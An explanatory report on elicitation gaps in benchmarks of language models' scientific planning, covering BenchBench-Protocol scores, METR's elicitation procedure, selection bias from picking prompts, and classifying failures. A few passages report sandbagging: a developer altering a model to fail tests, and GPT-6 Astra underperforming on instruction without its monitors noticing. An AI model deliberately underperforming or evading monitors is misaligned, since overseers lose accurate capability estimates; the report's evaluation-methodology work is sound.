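# Elicitation gaps in tests of how well language models plan scientific work

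## What is measured, and what an elicitation gap is

An elicitation gap is the difference between a language model's score on a test and the best score the same model could get with more help. Help can mean clearer instructions, worked examples, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. Researchers call all of these elicitation, as long as they come after the developer has finished building the model. The idea applies to any test, but it probably matters most for long, open-ended tasks, where a capable model has more chances to fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Scientific planning is one such task. It involves working out an ordered set of steps, materials, controls and measurements that would answer a scientific question or reach a laboratory goal.

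A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further by its developer to follow requests. The text a person sends it is the prompt. On its own, the model only writes text back. To let it search the web, run a calculation or order a simulated experiment, engineers put other software around it, called the scaffold (many papers say "harness"). The scaffold formats the prompts, runs the tool calls that the model writes and controls when the model continues or stops. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the scaffold affected results about as much as changing the model did.

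Grading a plan is harder than grading an exam because several different plans can all be good. Evaluators therefore write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good plan should meet. Experts would take too long to apply a rubric to thousands of answers, so most benchmarks use a second language model, called the model grader, to do it.

### Four kinds of planning test

In the most direct kind of test, the model writes a protocol, which is a recipe for laboratory work. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests protocol generation alongside question answering, step ordering and error correction, using tasks drawn from 27,000 biological protocols. Those other tasks are closer to reading than to planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026 by Benchling, a company that makes software for life-science laboratories, is a stricter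 test. It gave models 50 requests, each for a particular plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and an inventory of starting materials. One request is to swap a green fluorescent protein for a red one and change a single building block of the protein it labels. The model writes its protocol in a language of 42 laboratory operations, and a simulator executes it. The protocol passes only if it ends with one isolated product that matches the hidden target sequence. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight systems, passed 27.0% of the time.

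Scientists modify existing protocols more often than they write new ones from scratch. Suppose a scientist wants to adapt a published protocol for staining cells on glass coverslips to a plastic plate with 96 small wells. The volumes have to shrink, the washing has to be gentler, and the microscope may not focus through the bottom of the plate. A model that changes only the volumes has done just the easy part. The tasks in BenchBench-Protocol, this report's running example, are of this general type.

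In a third format, models turn an idea into a research plan. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, extracted ideas from 200 papers at a leading machine-learning conference and had models write a plan for each, covering background, key literature, methods, first experiments, and resources and ethics. Their rubrics are yes/no questions about what any sound plan for that idea would need. In an invented example, the idea is to test whether a rainfall model trained in one country works in another. Two sound plans could use different weather records, but both would need a locally trained model for comparison.

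Other benchmarks let the model act step by step in a simulated laboratory. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), the model runs four greenhouse compartments for a year. Each crop takes 180 days, and stopping one early discards it. The model chooses temperatures, light hours and other settings, reads measurements as the plants grow, and finally recommends one set of settings. The evaluators score that recommendation by its profit per square metre in weather the model never saw. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools, a summary of the greenhouse's state, the six most recent turns and a short notebook the model keeps.

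The SlowLab results show why elicitation matters. Three low-cost models finished at 28.0 to 29.6 euros per square metre, about level with a standard grower's settings (29.3), while a numerical optimiser reached 33.6. But as Ding and Feng point out, the optimiser started from the grower's settings, which the models did not have. Some of the models' shortfall may therefore come from information missing from the prompt.

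### How BenchBench-Protocol works

Benchling published *BenchBench-Protocol* in August 2026. Most benchmarks of this sort begin with experts inventing tasks, but this one draws its tasks from work scientists had already done. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling's platform, and treated the differences as a record of what a real experiment had required. They turned each difference into a question, phrased as a scientist might put it to a chatbot, and a rubric covering the change and its consequences for later steps.

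At least two reviewers, each with a relevant PhD and three or more years of laboratory work, then checked every task. A task stayed in the set only if they rated it "Very Strong" or "Excellent" for relevance, the scientific soundness of the question, the accuracy of the rubric and overall quality. That left 149 tasks from 96 protocols in nine areas of biology.

Sorted by the kind of judgment that carries the most weight in the rubric, 38 tasks are about auditing a plan, 35 about interpreting a result, 29 about troubleshooting, 23 about what to record and 4 about proposing a follow-up experiment. Only 14 are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure, although the name suggests that most would be. The score therefore mixes planning with related skills, and a gain from better elicitation could come from any of them.

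For each task the model gets the question, the published protocol and access to the internet, and returns one written answer. A model grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at each criterion separately and awards 0, 1 or 2 points: nothing, partial credit or full credit. The score for an answer is

score = 100% × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (sum of weight × 2)

In the invented coverslip example, the rubric might give adjusting the volumes a weight of 5, gentler washing 3 and checking the microscope 2. An answer that gets the volumes right, mentions washing vaguely and omits the microscope check would then score 5×2 + 3×1 + 2×0 = 13 points out of a possible 20, or 65%. Sivakumar and colleagues ran each model ten times per task and averaged the results, so the headline number is the average score for a single attempt.

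| Model | Developer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 41.3% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 39.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 38.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 34.1% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% (95% confidence interval 56.8% to 61.5%), and its average stays between 56% and 64% in all nine areas of biology. The score is the average share of the available credit that an answer earned, not the share of tasks the model solved. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes how answers fall short. Some read sensibly but take a measurement at face value without considering calibration, or treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't.

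Developers have since released stronger models, but no scores for them on these 149 tasks seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. The closest result is from BenchBench-Cloning, where GPT-6 Astra leads with 30.6% over all 65 tasks (50 protocols and 15 design problems). That score is lower because the test is different and gives no credit for a nearly correct protocol, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would beat 59.2% on the older benchmark.

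### Defining the gap

Write S(M, e) for the score of model M on some fixed test under elicitation e. Here e stands for the whole setup: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them, and any further training. Let e₀ be the setup behind the reported score, and let E be the set of setups that the evaluator is willing to allow. Then

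gap(M, E, e₀) = [ maximum of S(M, e) over all e in E ] − S(M, e₀)

As long as E includes e₀, the gap cannot be negative. Adding more setups to E can raise the gap but cannot lower it. The gap also cannot exceed the headroom, which is the credit the model has not yet earned. For Claude Opus 5 on BenchBench-Protocol, the headroom is 40.8 points. No human experts took the test, so it is unknown whether anyone could earn all of it.

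The size of the gap depends on E. The gap is zero for every model if E contains only e₀, and close to the entire headroom if E contains a prompt with the answer in it. In the second case, the gap doesn't measure planning. Huang and colleagues deliberately did something similar when they gave a model the original paper and had it write the plan from that, to estimate the highest score their benchmark allows. Useful choices of E lie between these extremes, and the elicitation gap of model M is undefined until E is specified.

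Sivakumar and colleagues ran each system on BenchBench-Cloning at three reasoning settings, which control how much text the model works through before it answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.4% at the low setting, 26.5% at high and 30.6% at max. If Benchling had reported only the low score, the elicitation gap would be 7.1 points for an evaluator who allows low and high, and 11.2 points for one who also allows max. But Benchling reported the max score as its headline result, so the gap within these three settings is zero.

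Gemini 3.8 Flash's score instead fell from 10.8% at its low setting to 8.6% at its highest, the setting used in the headline table. The formula gives a gap of 2.2 points, which is well within the margin of error because the interval around each score is about ten points wide. S(M, e) is always an estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is partly luck, so a gap computed this way tends to be too large unless the evaluator confirms the best setup on fresh tasks.

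E also includes what the person doing the eliciting already knows, which is easy to overlook. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five systems on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics records, each graded on 20 to 22 criteria. They then picked five central decisions that every system had got wrong and added one sentence to each prompt, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. It got all five right. In one task, several compounds kill cells, and the model must choose the next experiment. Four of the five systems had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 20% to 75% when the prompt included "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander". Its gains on the other four tasks ranged from 5 to 41 points.

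The 55-point difference is an elicitation gap if E includes hints from someone who knows where the model went wrong. A scientist who doesn't know the answer could not have written the hint for that task, and so could not get the hinted score. This limit would not apply to a general instruction to the same effect, written before anyone had seen the failures. Reilly and colleagues also ran each hinted task only once, so the individual figures are rough. The experiment does support the conclusion that the model failed these decisions for some reason other than a lack of biological knowledge.

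The term comes from AI safety research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, trace it to work at the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Apollo used the phrase "evals gap" for models that fail when a tester asks a bare question but succeed with better tools and scaffolding. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without its elicitation setup, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Much of the literature falls short of that standard. Among papers on reasoning models in their audit, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the testers had switched the reasoning on, and a reader who doesn't know e₀ cannot compute a gap from it. Their paper also measures a "publication elicitation gap", which includes the lag between the model a study tested and the best one available at the time. This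 quantity is useful, but it involves a change of model, whereas an elicitation gap holds M fixed.

### Other reasons a score can mislead

A low score may reflect poor elicitation, but there are other explanations, and some of them push scores up.

Faulty grading can distort scores. Huang and colleagues compared several model graders with human experts on 30 plans and found that all of them gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. On BenchBench-Protocol, the same answers score higher under a different grader. Brueckner and colleagues had three model graders score nine models on scientists' requests and concluded that the ranking of the models was reproducible, but their absolute scores depended on how they were graded. Grading errors can also be mistaken for elicitation effects. If a new prompt makes plans longer and the grader favors long plans, the measured gap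 grows even though the planning hasn't changed.

Memorised answers inflate scores, because a model trained on the source paper can reproduce its plan without planning anything. Huang and colleagues left out any paper publicly available before October 2024, when GPT-5's training data ends. A model trained later may have all 200 papers in its training data, so their solution is to rebuild the test from newer papers.

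Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, checked more directly whether models were answering from memory. Their 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. The model designs its own experiments, and a second AI system returns readings based on those records. The top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100. With no budget for experiments, neither of the two models they tried passed any task. When they changed the hidden truth about the laboratory but kept the briefing identical, the model's conclusion changed to match in 8 of 10 cases. Web access is a legitimate form of elicitation unless the search turns up the answer, so Wan and Zhu blocked the source records.

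A test can also differ from real work. BenchBench-Protocol allows one answer and no clarifying questions, and its makers chose tasks for their difficulty, so the score may be a poor measure of how well a model makes routine adjustments. The requests in K-Bench, 178 opening messages from users of a scientific AI service, are often vague, and 70% came with files attached. Grading only a written plan can also miss decisions that the model handles well later. Wan and Zhu had Claude Opus 5.5 write a plan before each run and compared it with what the model then did. Decisions that the plan spelled out in full earned 87% of their possible score in the run, while those it never mentioned still earned 62%. A grader who saw only the plan would have given the unmentioned decisions no credit.

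### Who needs the answer

Safety evaluators want E to be large because they need to know what a determined person could get out of a model, which a test with a plain prompt can miss. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also describes varying the effort to represent different kinds of user, because malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. Each kind of user has its own E, so the same model has a different gap for each.

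Forecasters also use the number, because what a model does today with a lot of help may preview what later models will do with little. The AI Security Institute considers this a promising method that takes few resources, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

A scientist choosing a tool has nearly the opposite problem from the safety evaluator. Their E may be one prompt in an ordinary product, so a benchmark run at the highest reasoning settings, as BenchBench-Protocol was, can overstate the performance they will get. The reasoning setting can also affect which model is the better choice. On BenchBench-Cloning, GPT-6 Astra beats the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol by 8.4 points when both run at the max setting. At the low setting, the difference is 2.3 points, with wide error bars, and each protocol attempt costs 57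 cents with Astra and 12 cents with Sol.

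## Choosing the baseline, the effort allowed and the test set

Evaluators measuring an elicitation gap have to choose the baseline, the setups to allow, the budget and the tasks to hold back for a final test before running anything. If they make these choices after seeing some scores, they can arrive at almost any gap, often without meaning to.

### Whose effort to model

A casual user types a question into a chat product and takes the first answer, so E is a single prompt at default settings. A skilled scientist would supply missing details, notice a bad step and ask again. The developer can do much more, including training the model further and removing its refusals of dangerous requests.

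The results can differ in kind as well as in size. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on the model's testing, describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual trained refusals, fell well short of running one by itself. The finished model refused, which shows what an ordinary user would get, but only the helpful-only result is evidence about the model's ability.

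In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for modelling a determined expert. Someone may fine-tune a model that was openly released or stolen. Many people will also try many different prompts on a widely used model. And a developer could have altered a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with when the evaluator actively tries to raise the score.

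Regulators have begun to require some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to the people likely to misuse the model and to its expected use. For laboratory planning, the likely misuser could be a well-funded group with its own scaffold, and the expected user a graduate student with a chat window. One score can't represent both, so an evaluator who follows the code strictly probably needs two.

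### The baseline and the budget

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain that the meaning of this difference depends on the setup. If both models ran in the same scaffold, the difference comes from the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the test compares two complete systems, and it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the models. A measurement of an elicitation gap should use the same model throughout and change only the setup.

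Official guidance is similar. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of nine countries and the European Union, publishes advice for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the part that covers elicitation. The scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same across a comparison. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a model's results with an unsuitable prompt are poor evidence of what it could do with a good one.

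The easiest way to produce a large gap is to start from a weak baseline. On BenchBench-Protocol, the natural baseline is Benchling's own setup, which includes internet access. If a research team gave its new scaffold internet access but compared it with a model that had none, part of the measured gain would come from the internet access.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model should complete half the time. Its default scaffolds are fairly general, and sceptics thought that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It also runs GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which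 proposes several actions at each step and rates them. Across many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These were mostly software tasks, and a scaffold built for laboratory work might still help with laboratory plans, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a more elaborate scaffold means better elicitation.

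The same test also shows how to check whether a budget is large enough. For each model, METR first gave both scaffolds the same number of tokens (the word fragments used to measure how much a model reads and writes), with 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The scores of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR quadrupled its budget to 32 million. The estimated time horizon barely changed. A large rise would have meant that the original comparison partly measured which scaffold used tokens faster.

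Staff time is also part of the budget, and it is harder to report. The AI Security Institute notes in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much improvement each extra unit of effort would bring. A fuller report would give the score after a day, a week and a month of staff work. METR's *Resources* page suggests that a small team with some experience of such evaluations should be able to follow METR's guidelines within roughly a month.

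### METR's elicitation procedure

METR wrote its 2024 guidelines with autonomous agents in mind but intended them for any kind of ability. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools properly, then giving it the best available scaffold, with room to reason step by step and some way of handling tasks too long for its memory. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator should use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as formatting a tool call needs more work before the evaluation continues.

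The evaluators then tune on a development set. They read the failed runs, sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them (the next section explains METR's classes), make repairs and run the tasks again. They can stop once they have dealt with every trivial failure and every other major type of failure, or once they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

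The repairs have to be general. In the coverslip example, the team might see that the model often rescales the volumes and goes no further. The instruction "Check what each change does to the later steps" would help with many tasks, while "Check that the microscope can focus through the plate" would help with only one and would make the development score a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

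The evaluators then run the test set. METR still lets them repair trivial failures at this stage by rerunning the task, patching the problem and continuing, or counting the run as a success. They must leave other failures as they are, except for types they had already decided to patch. A reviewer can check this from the transcripts, because every run counted as a failure needs a summary of what went wrong.

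The rule makes sense for safety testing, where a developer may want a low score and could blame a broken tool for it. METR treats a score that falls after reruns as evidence of gaming. Someone trying to prove that a benchmark understates a model has the opposite incentive, because every "trivial" failure counted as a success widens the gap. METR accepts that misclassified failures can cause an overestimate. Publishing the score both with and without the repairs would be safer.

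The scores can also give warning signs. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the team has probably fitted its setup to the development tasks. METR suggests trying a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning did harm. Widely varying scores on a single task are also suspicious. METR gives the example of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which could mean the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes.

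At the end, the evaluators write a report in which they explain why the model fell short in each imperfect test run, list the warning signs, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar reference model. As a further check, it mentions models with a deliberately hidden ability, which a later section discusses.

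METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. It has since kept the same basic procedure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix trivial failures on a small development set, then move to a larger, separate test set with six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in all. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and both software and human reviewers look for cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR's account doesn't include a second team, although the comparison with Claude Code and Codex served part of the same purpose.

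### Checklists and registered plans

METR's guidelines are mostly about how hard to try and when to stop, while the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 checklist is more about the design of the experiment. The institute's researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leaks between tuning and test data, and look for glaring failures they can fix. They report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. This matters because if ten teams each try a different prompt and only the most successful one writes up its result, readers see a gain that may be only luck.

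Writing the plan down in public makes such omissions easier to catch. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-phase protocol centred on this practice. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan. Before collecting any data, they submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, where it can stay private at first. This step, called pre-registration, is common in medicine and psychology. The remaining phases cover data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators may depart from the plan, but the final report has to explain every departure.

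Elicitation is a little awkward to preregister, because nobody can register the best prompt before finding it. But an evaluator can register the allowed setups, the budget, the rule for picking a winner, the list of test tasks, how many times anyone will run them, and which failures the evaluator will repair. Some behavioural experiments on AI agents need such a plan even more because they have no test set to hold out, a problem that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes.

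So far, the case for PREP-Eval rests mainly on the experience of other fields. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six examples, but five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so none can show whether registering a plan first would have changed an evaluation's conclusions.

### How picking the best prompt creates a false gap

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 pass/fail tasks. Unknown to them, the prompts are equally good, and in the long run the model passes half of all such tasks with any of them. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its error from chance alone, is

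√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The evaluator keeps the prompt with the highest score. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the ten scores were unrelated, the winner would look 7.7 points better than it is. In practice the scores are related, because every prompt faces the same tasks and an easy batch raises all ten scores together. Only the luck that the prompts don't share can separate them. If ρ is the correlation between any two prompts' scores, the winner will beat the average by about

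1.54 × 5 × √(1 − ρ) points

At ρ = 0.5 this comes to 5.4 points, and the evaluator has "found" an elicitation gap that doesn't exist. Trying more prompts makes the error larger, though not in proportion:

| Equally good prompts tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

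A separate test set removes this error because the winning prompt's luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. When the evaluator runs the winning prompt and the baseline on 100 new tasks, each has an expected score of 50%. The measured gap will still be a few points off in either direction, but it is no longer biased upward. If the winning prompt really is better, the new tasks will, on average, show the real part of the gain.

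This works only if the evaluator picks the winner before looking at the test scores. Someone who runs three finalists on the test set and reports the best is selecting again, and at ρ = 0.5 the expected error rises back to 3.0 points. METR went further when it measured the effect of its own elicitation work, using new tasks outside its main suite because the main suite had influenced how it designed its scaffolds.

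There is less agreement on how many tasks to hold back. The International Network, drawing on the UK institute's protocol, suggests 2 to 5 tasks for first explorations, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. METR does nearly the reverse, keeping its larger set for the test.

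METR's division looks better for a benchmark of 149 tasks. The network's rule would leave between 30 and 45 BenchBench-Protocol tasks for the final test. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5's score was about ±2.4 points with all 149 tasks. It would be about twice as wide with a quarter of them, assuming most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. An evaluator who adjusts prompts by hand can learn a lot from 30 or 40 tasks and keep the rest for the final test. Fine-tuning may need more examples than that, in which case it would be better to get them from outside the benchmark.

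### Comparing two setups on the same tasks

Even with a clean test set, noise can hide a real gain if the evaluator treats the two scores as coming from different tasks. A paired comparison avoids this by taking the difference in scores on each task, then averaging those differences.

Say the baseline passes 45 of 100 tasks and the tuned setup passes 55. The gap is 10 points. An unpaired calculation gives it a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24, so the gain could easily be zero. Now look at the individual tasks. The tuned setup passed 15 that the baseline failed, failed 5 that the baseline passed, and did the same as the baseline on the other 80. The standard error of the average difference is

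√((0.20 − 0.10²) ÷ 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

where 0.20 is the share of tasks on which the results differ and 0.10 is the average difference. The interval shrinks to between 1.5 and 18.5, and zero is no longer in it. The method works for rubric scores too. If a benchmark runs each task ten times, as BenchBench-Protocol does, the evaluator averages the ten scores under each setup before subtracting.

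This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. BenchBench-Protocol's 149 tasks come from 96 protocols. If a new prompt helps the model understand a protocol, it will probably help with every question about it, so three questions on one protocol are weaker evidence than one question on each of three protocols.

The remedy is to resample by source document. The evaluator draws at random 96 times from the 96 protocols, allowing repeats, and includes all the tasks from each protocol every time it is drawn. They calculate the average difference, repeat the process several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. All tasks from one protocol should also go on the same side of the split between development and test sets, so that the team doesn't tune on one question about a protocol and test on another.

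The correction can be large when a few documents supply many tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks above came from 20 protocols, five from each, and the differences for tasks from the same protocol had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The standard error would rise from 4.4 to 6.5 points, and the interval would again include zero. BenchBench-Protocol has only about 1.6 tasks per protocol, so its correction is probably small.

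Another option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates both how hard each task is and how well each system does. NIST, the US standards agency, tried one on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current methods. All three benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check, so it is less clear how much the method would help with graded plans.

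### Units for a gap

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but a ten-point gain may be small for a weak model and large for one already near the top of the scale. Dividing the gap by the headroom, the distance from the baseline score to 100%, adjusts for this. On BenchBench-Protocol, a ten-point gain would be 15% of the headroom for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which starts from 34.1%, and 25% for Claude Opus 5, which starts from 59.2%. But this calculation assumes that 100% is reachable. If errors in the rubrics meant that no answer could score above 85%, the same gain would be 39% of the headroom for Claude Opus 5.

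In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a more ambitious unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the elicitation. The "five to twenty times" figure that the AI Security Institute cites comes from their survey.

To express a method's gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, an evaluator needs to know how scores rise with training compute on the same test. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A method that adds 7 points is worth 10^(7/10), or about five times the compute. If each tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same method is worth 10^(7/5), or about 25 times the compute. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly scores rise with compute. Outsiders can rarely measure this for current commercial models, because they would need several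 models trained in the same way with known amounts of compute.

The five-to-twenty range applies to techniques used on the models of 2023, and developers have since built some of those techniques into training. In 2023, users often had to ask a model to reason step by step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn during training to reason at length before answering. The same request might now add very little, so the old multiplier is unsuitable for scores from BenchBench-Protocol. If a report gives both scores in points, with the interval around their difference, readers can work out the share of headroom.

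### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for models released in 2025. Anthropic gave the most detail on tests related to biological and other mass-casualty weapons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported using longer reasoning, tools, a helpful-only version and prompts revised after studying failures, and it gave results from five attempts on long virology questions. OpenAI wrote that it had used extra training, scaffolds and prompting for GPT-5 where relevant, but didn't specify which techniques it had used in which tests. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering in its weapons-related tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Its comparison covers which techniques developers reported, but doesn't show how many points any of them added.

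Some of the 2026 cards come closer to modelling a particular person's effort. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic combined automated biology tests with expert probing and two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Uplift trials measure how much a model improves what people can do. The participants do the elicitation themselves, so the result depends on their skill rather than on an evaluator's guess about it.

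OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how scores can change when the model hasn't. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, to correct for a misconfiguration. OpenAI also warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, since the graders, datasets and other details change over time. And when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it means that a clean monitoring report can't rule out an elicitation gap. Such a gap could matter for the next decision about the model, because OpenAI rated its biological and chemical capability High but not yet Critical, according to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*.

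Carro and colleagues reviewed recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, whether they had left out others they ran, or whether test data overlapped with training data. Readers need these details to estimate selection error. In Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the score for troubleshooting molecular-biology protocols rose from 67%, the previous best for any Claude model, to 70%, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The score on another protocol measure fell from 80% to 77%. A three-point change in either direction could come from the model, the prompt or luck. To tell which, readers would need to know the number of tasks, the setup used for each model and how many setups the developer had tried.

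## Separating planning errors from refusals, format errors and cut-off answers

A model can get a low score because it planned badly, but also because it refused, wrote a sound plan in a format the grading software couldn't read, or reached its output limit before finishing. An evaluator who counts all these other failures as bad planning will underestimate the model's planning ability, but one who excuses too many of them will overestimate it.

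### METR's three classes of failure

METR sorts failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs, according to how easily someone could fix them and whether the fix would work on other tasks.

Spurious failures are trivial ones that have little to do with ability, and the same small repair works almost everywhere. Evaluators may repair them even on the test set. In the coverslip example, the model might ask how much liquid each well holds and wait for a reply, although the test allows only one answer. It might rewrite three steps and leave the rest to the scientist. Or a bug in the scaffold might cut off the end of the published protocol before the model sees it. METR also counts refusals and broken formatting as spurious.

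A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might keep the original washing step because it hasn't learned that strong washing can pull the cells off, or it might change the dye concentration in step 3 but no longer account for the change by step 12. Evaluators should try to fix such failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count against the model.

Trade-offs are failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix could hurt performance on others. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it reaches its token limit before finishing the plan. Telling it to check less would let it finish this plan but could introduce mistakes into the next. METR lets evaluators either patch these failures wherever they occur, including on the test set, or look for a reasonable compromise on the development set and treat the remaining failures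 as real.

METR calls a failure caused by missing knowledge spurious if one sentence added to every prompt, such as "Nobody will answer questions", would supply that knowledge. The failure is real if the missing fact matters for only one task. GPT-6 Astra initially got five LabBench decisions wrong, then got them right after a one-sentence hint. Those initial failures were real by this rule, because each hint was specific to its task.

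When METR published these classes, it had not tested whether they are natural groups or respond to elicitation as it expected.

### Reading transcripts

To classify a failure, someone has to read the transcript, the record of the prompt, the model's output, its tool calls and their results. The reader looks for the first thing that went wrong, because it often causes later errors, and then asks what would have prevented it and whether other runs fail the same way.

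*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127. The answer from a small model, Qwen3-4B, stopped at line 63 with the claim that all the disks had arrived. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 was illegal, and the next 40 lines followed from that mistake. More room would not have saved the plan, so this is a planning error, although the ending alone might suggest that the model had cut its answer short.

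Real failures also differ in kind. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing the wrong move from recording a move's result wrongly. OpenAI's o4-mini mostly chose wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap places along a row, it mostly recorded the new position wrongly, often in long blocks of identical checkers. Numbering the checkers might help, although nobody had tried it. If it did, a failure that looked real would have an easy fix. How a failure is classified therefore depends partly on which fixes the evaluators know about, so another team could reasonably classify the same transcript differently.

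Cut-off answers need the most judgment, because they can belong to any of the classes. The failure is spurious if the evaluator mistakenly set the token limit too low, or if the model gave up with most of its budget unused. It is a trade-off if the model spent the budget on excessive checking, and real if the plan was too long for the model to keep track of.

Some evaluations count unusable answers separately. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle and marked each answer "Pass", "Fail" (readable but wrong) or "Collapse" (unreadable or incomplete). GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the time and almost never collapsed, while nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's results were collapses. These three labels are more informative than a pass rate, but "Collapse" still covers both a missing bracket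 and a plan the model couldn't finish.

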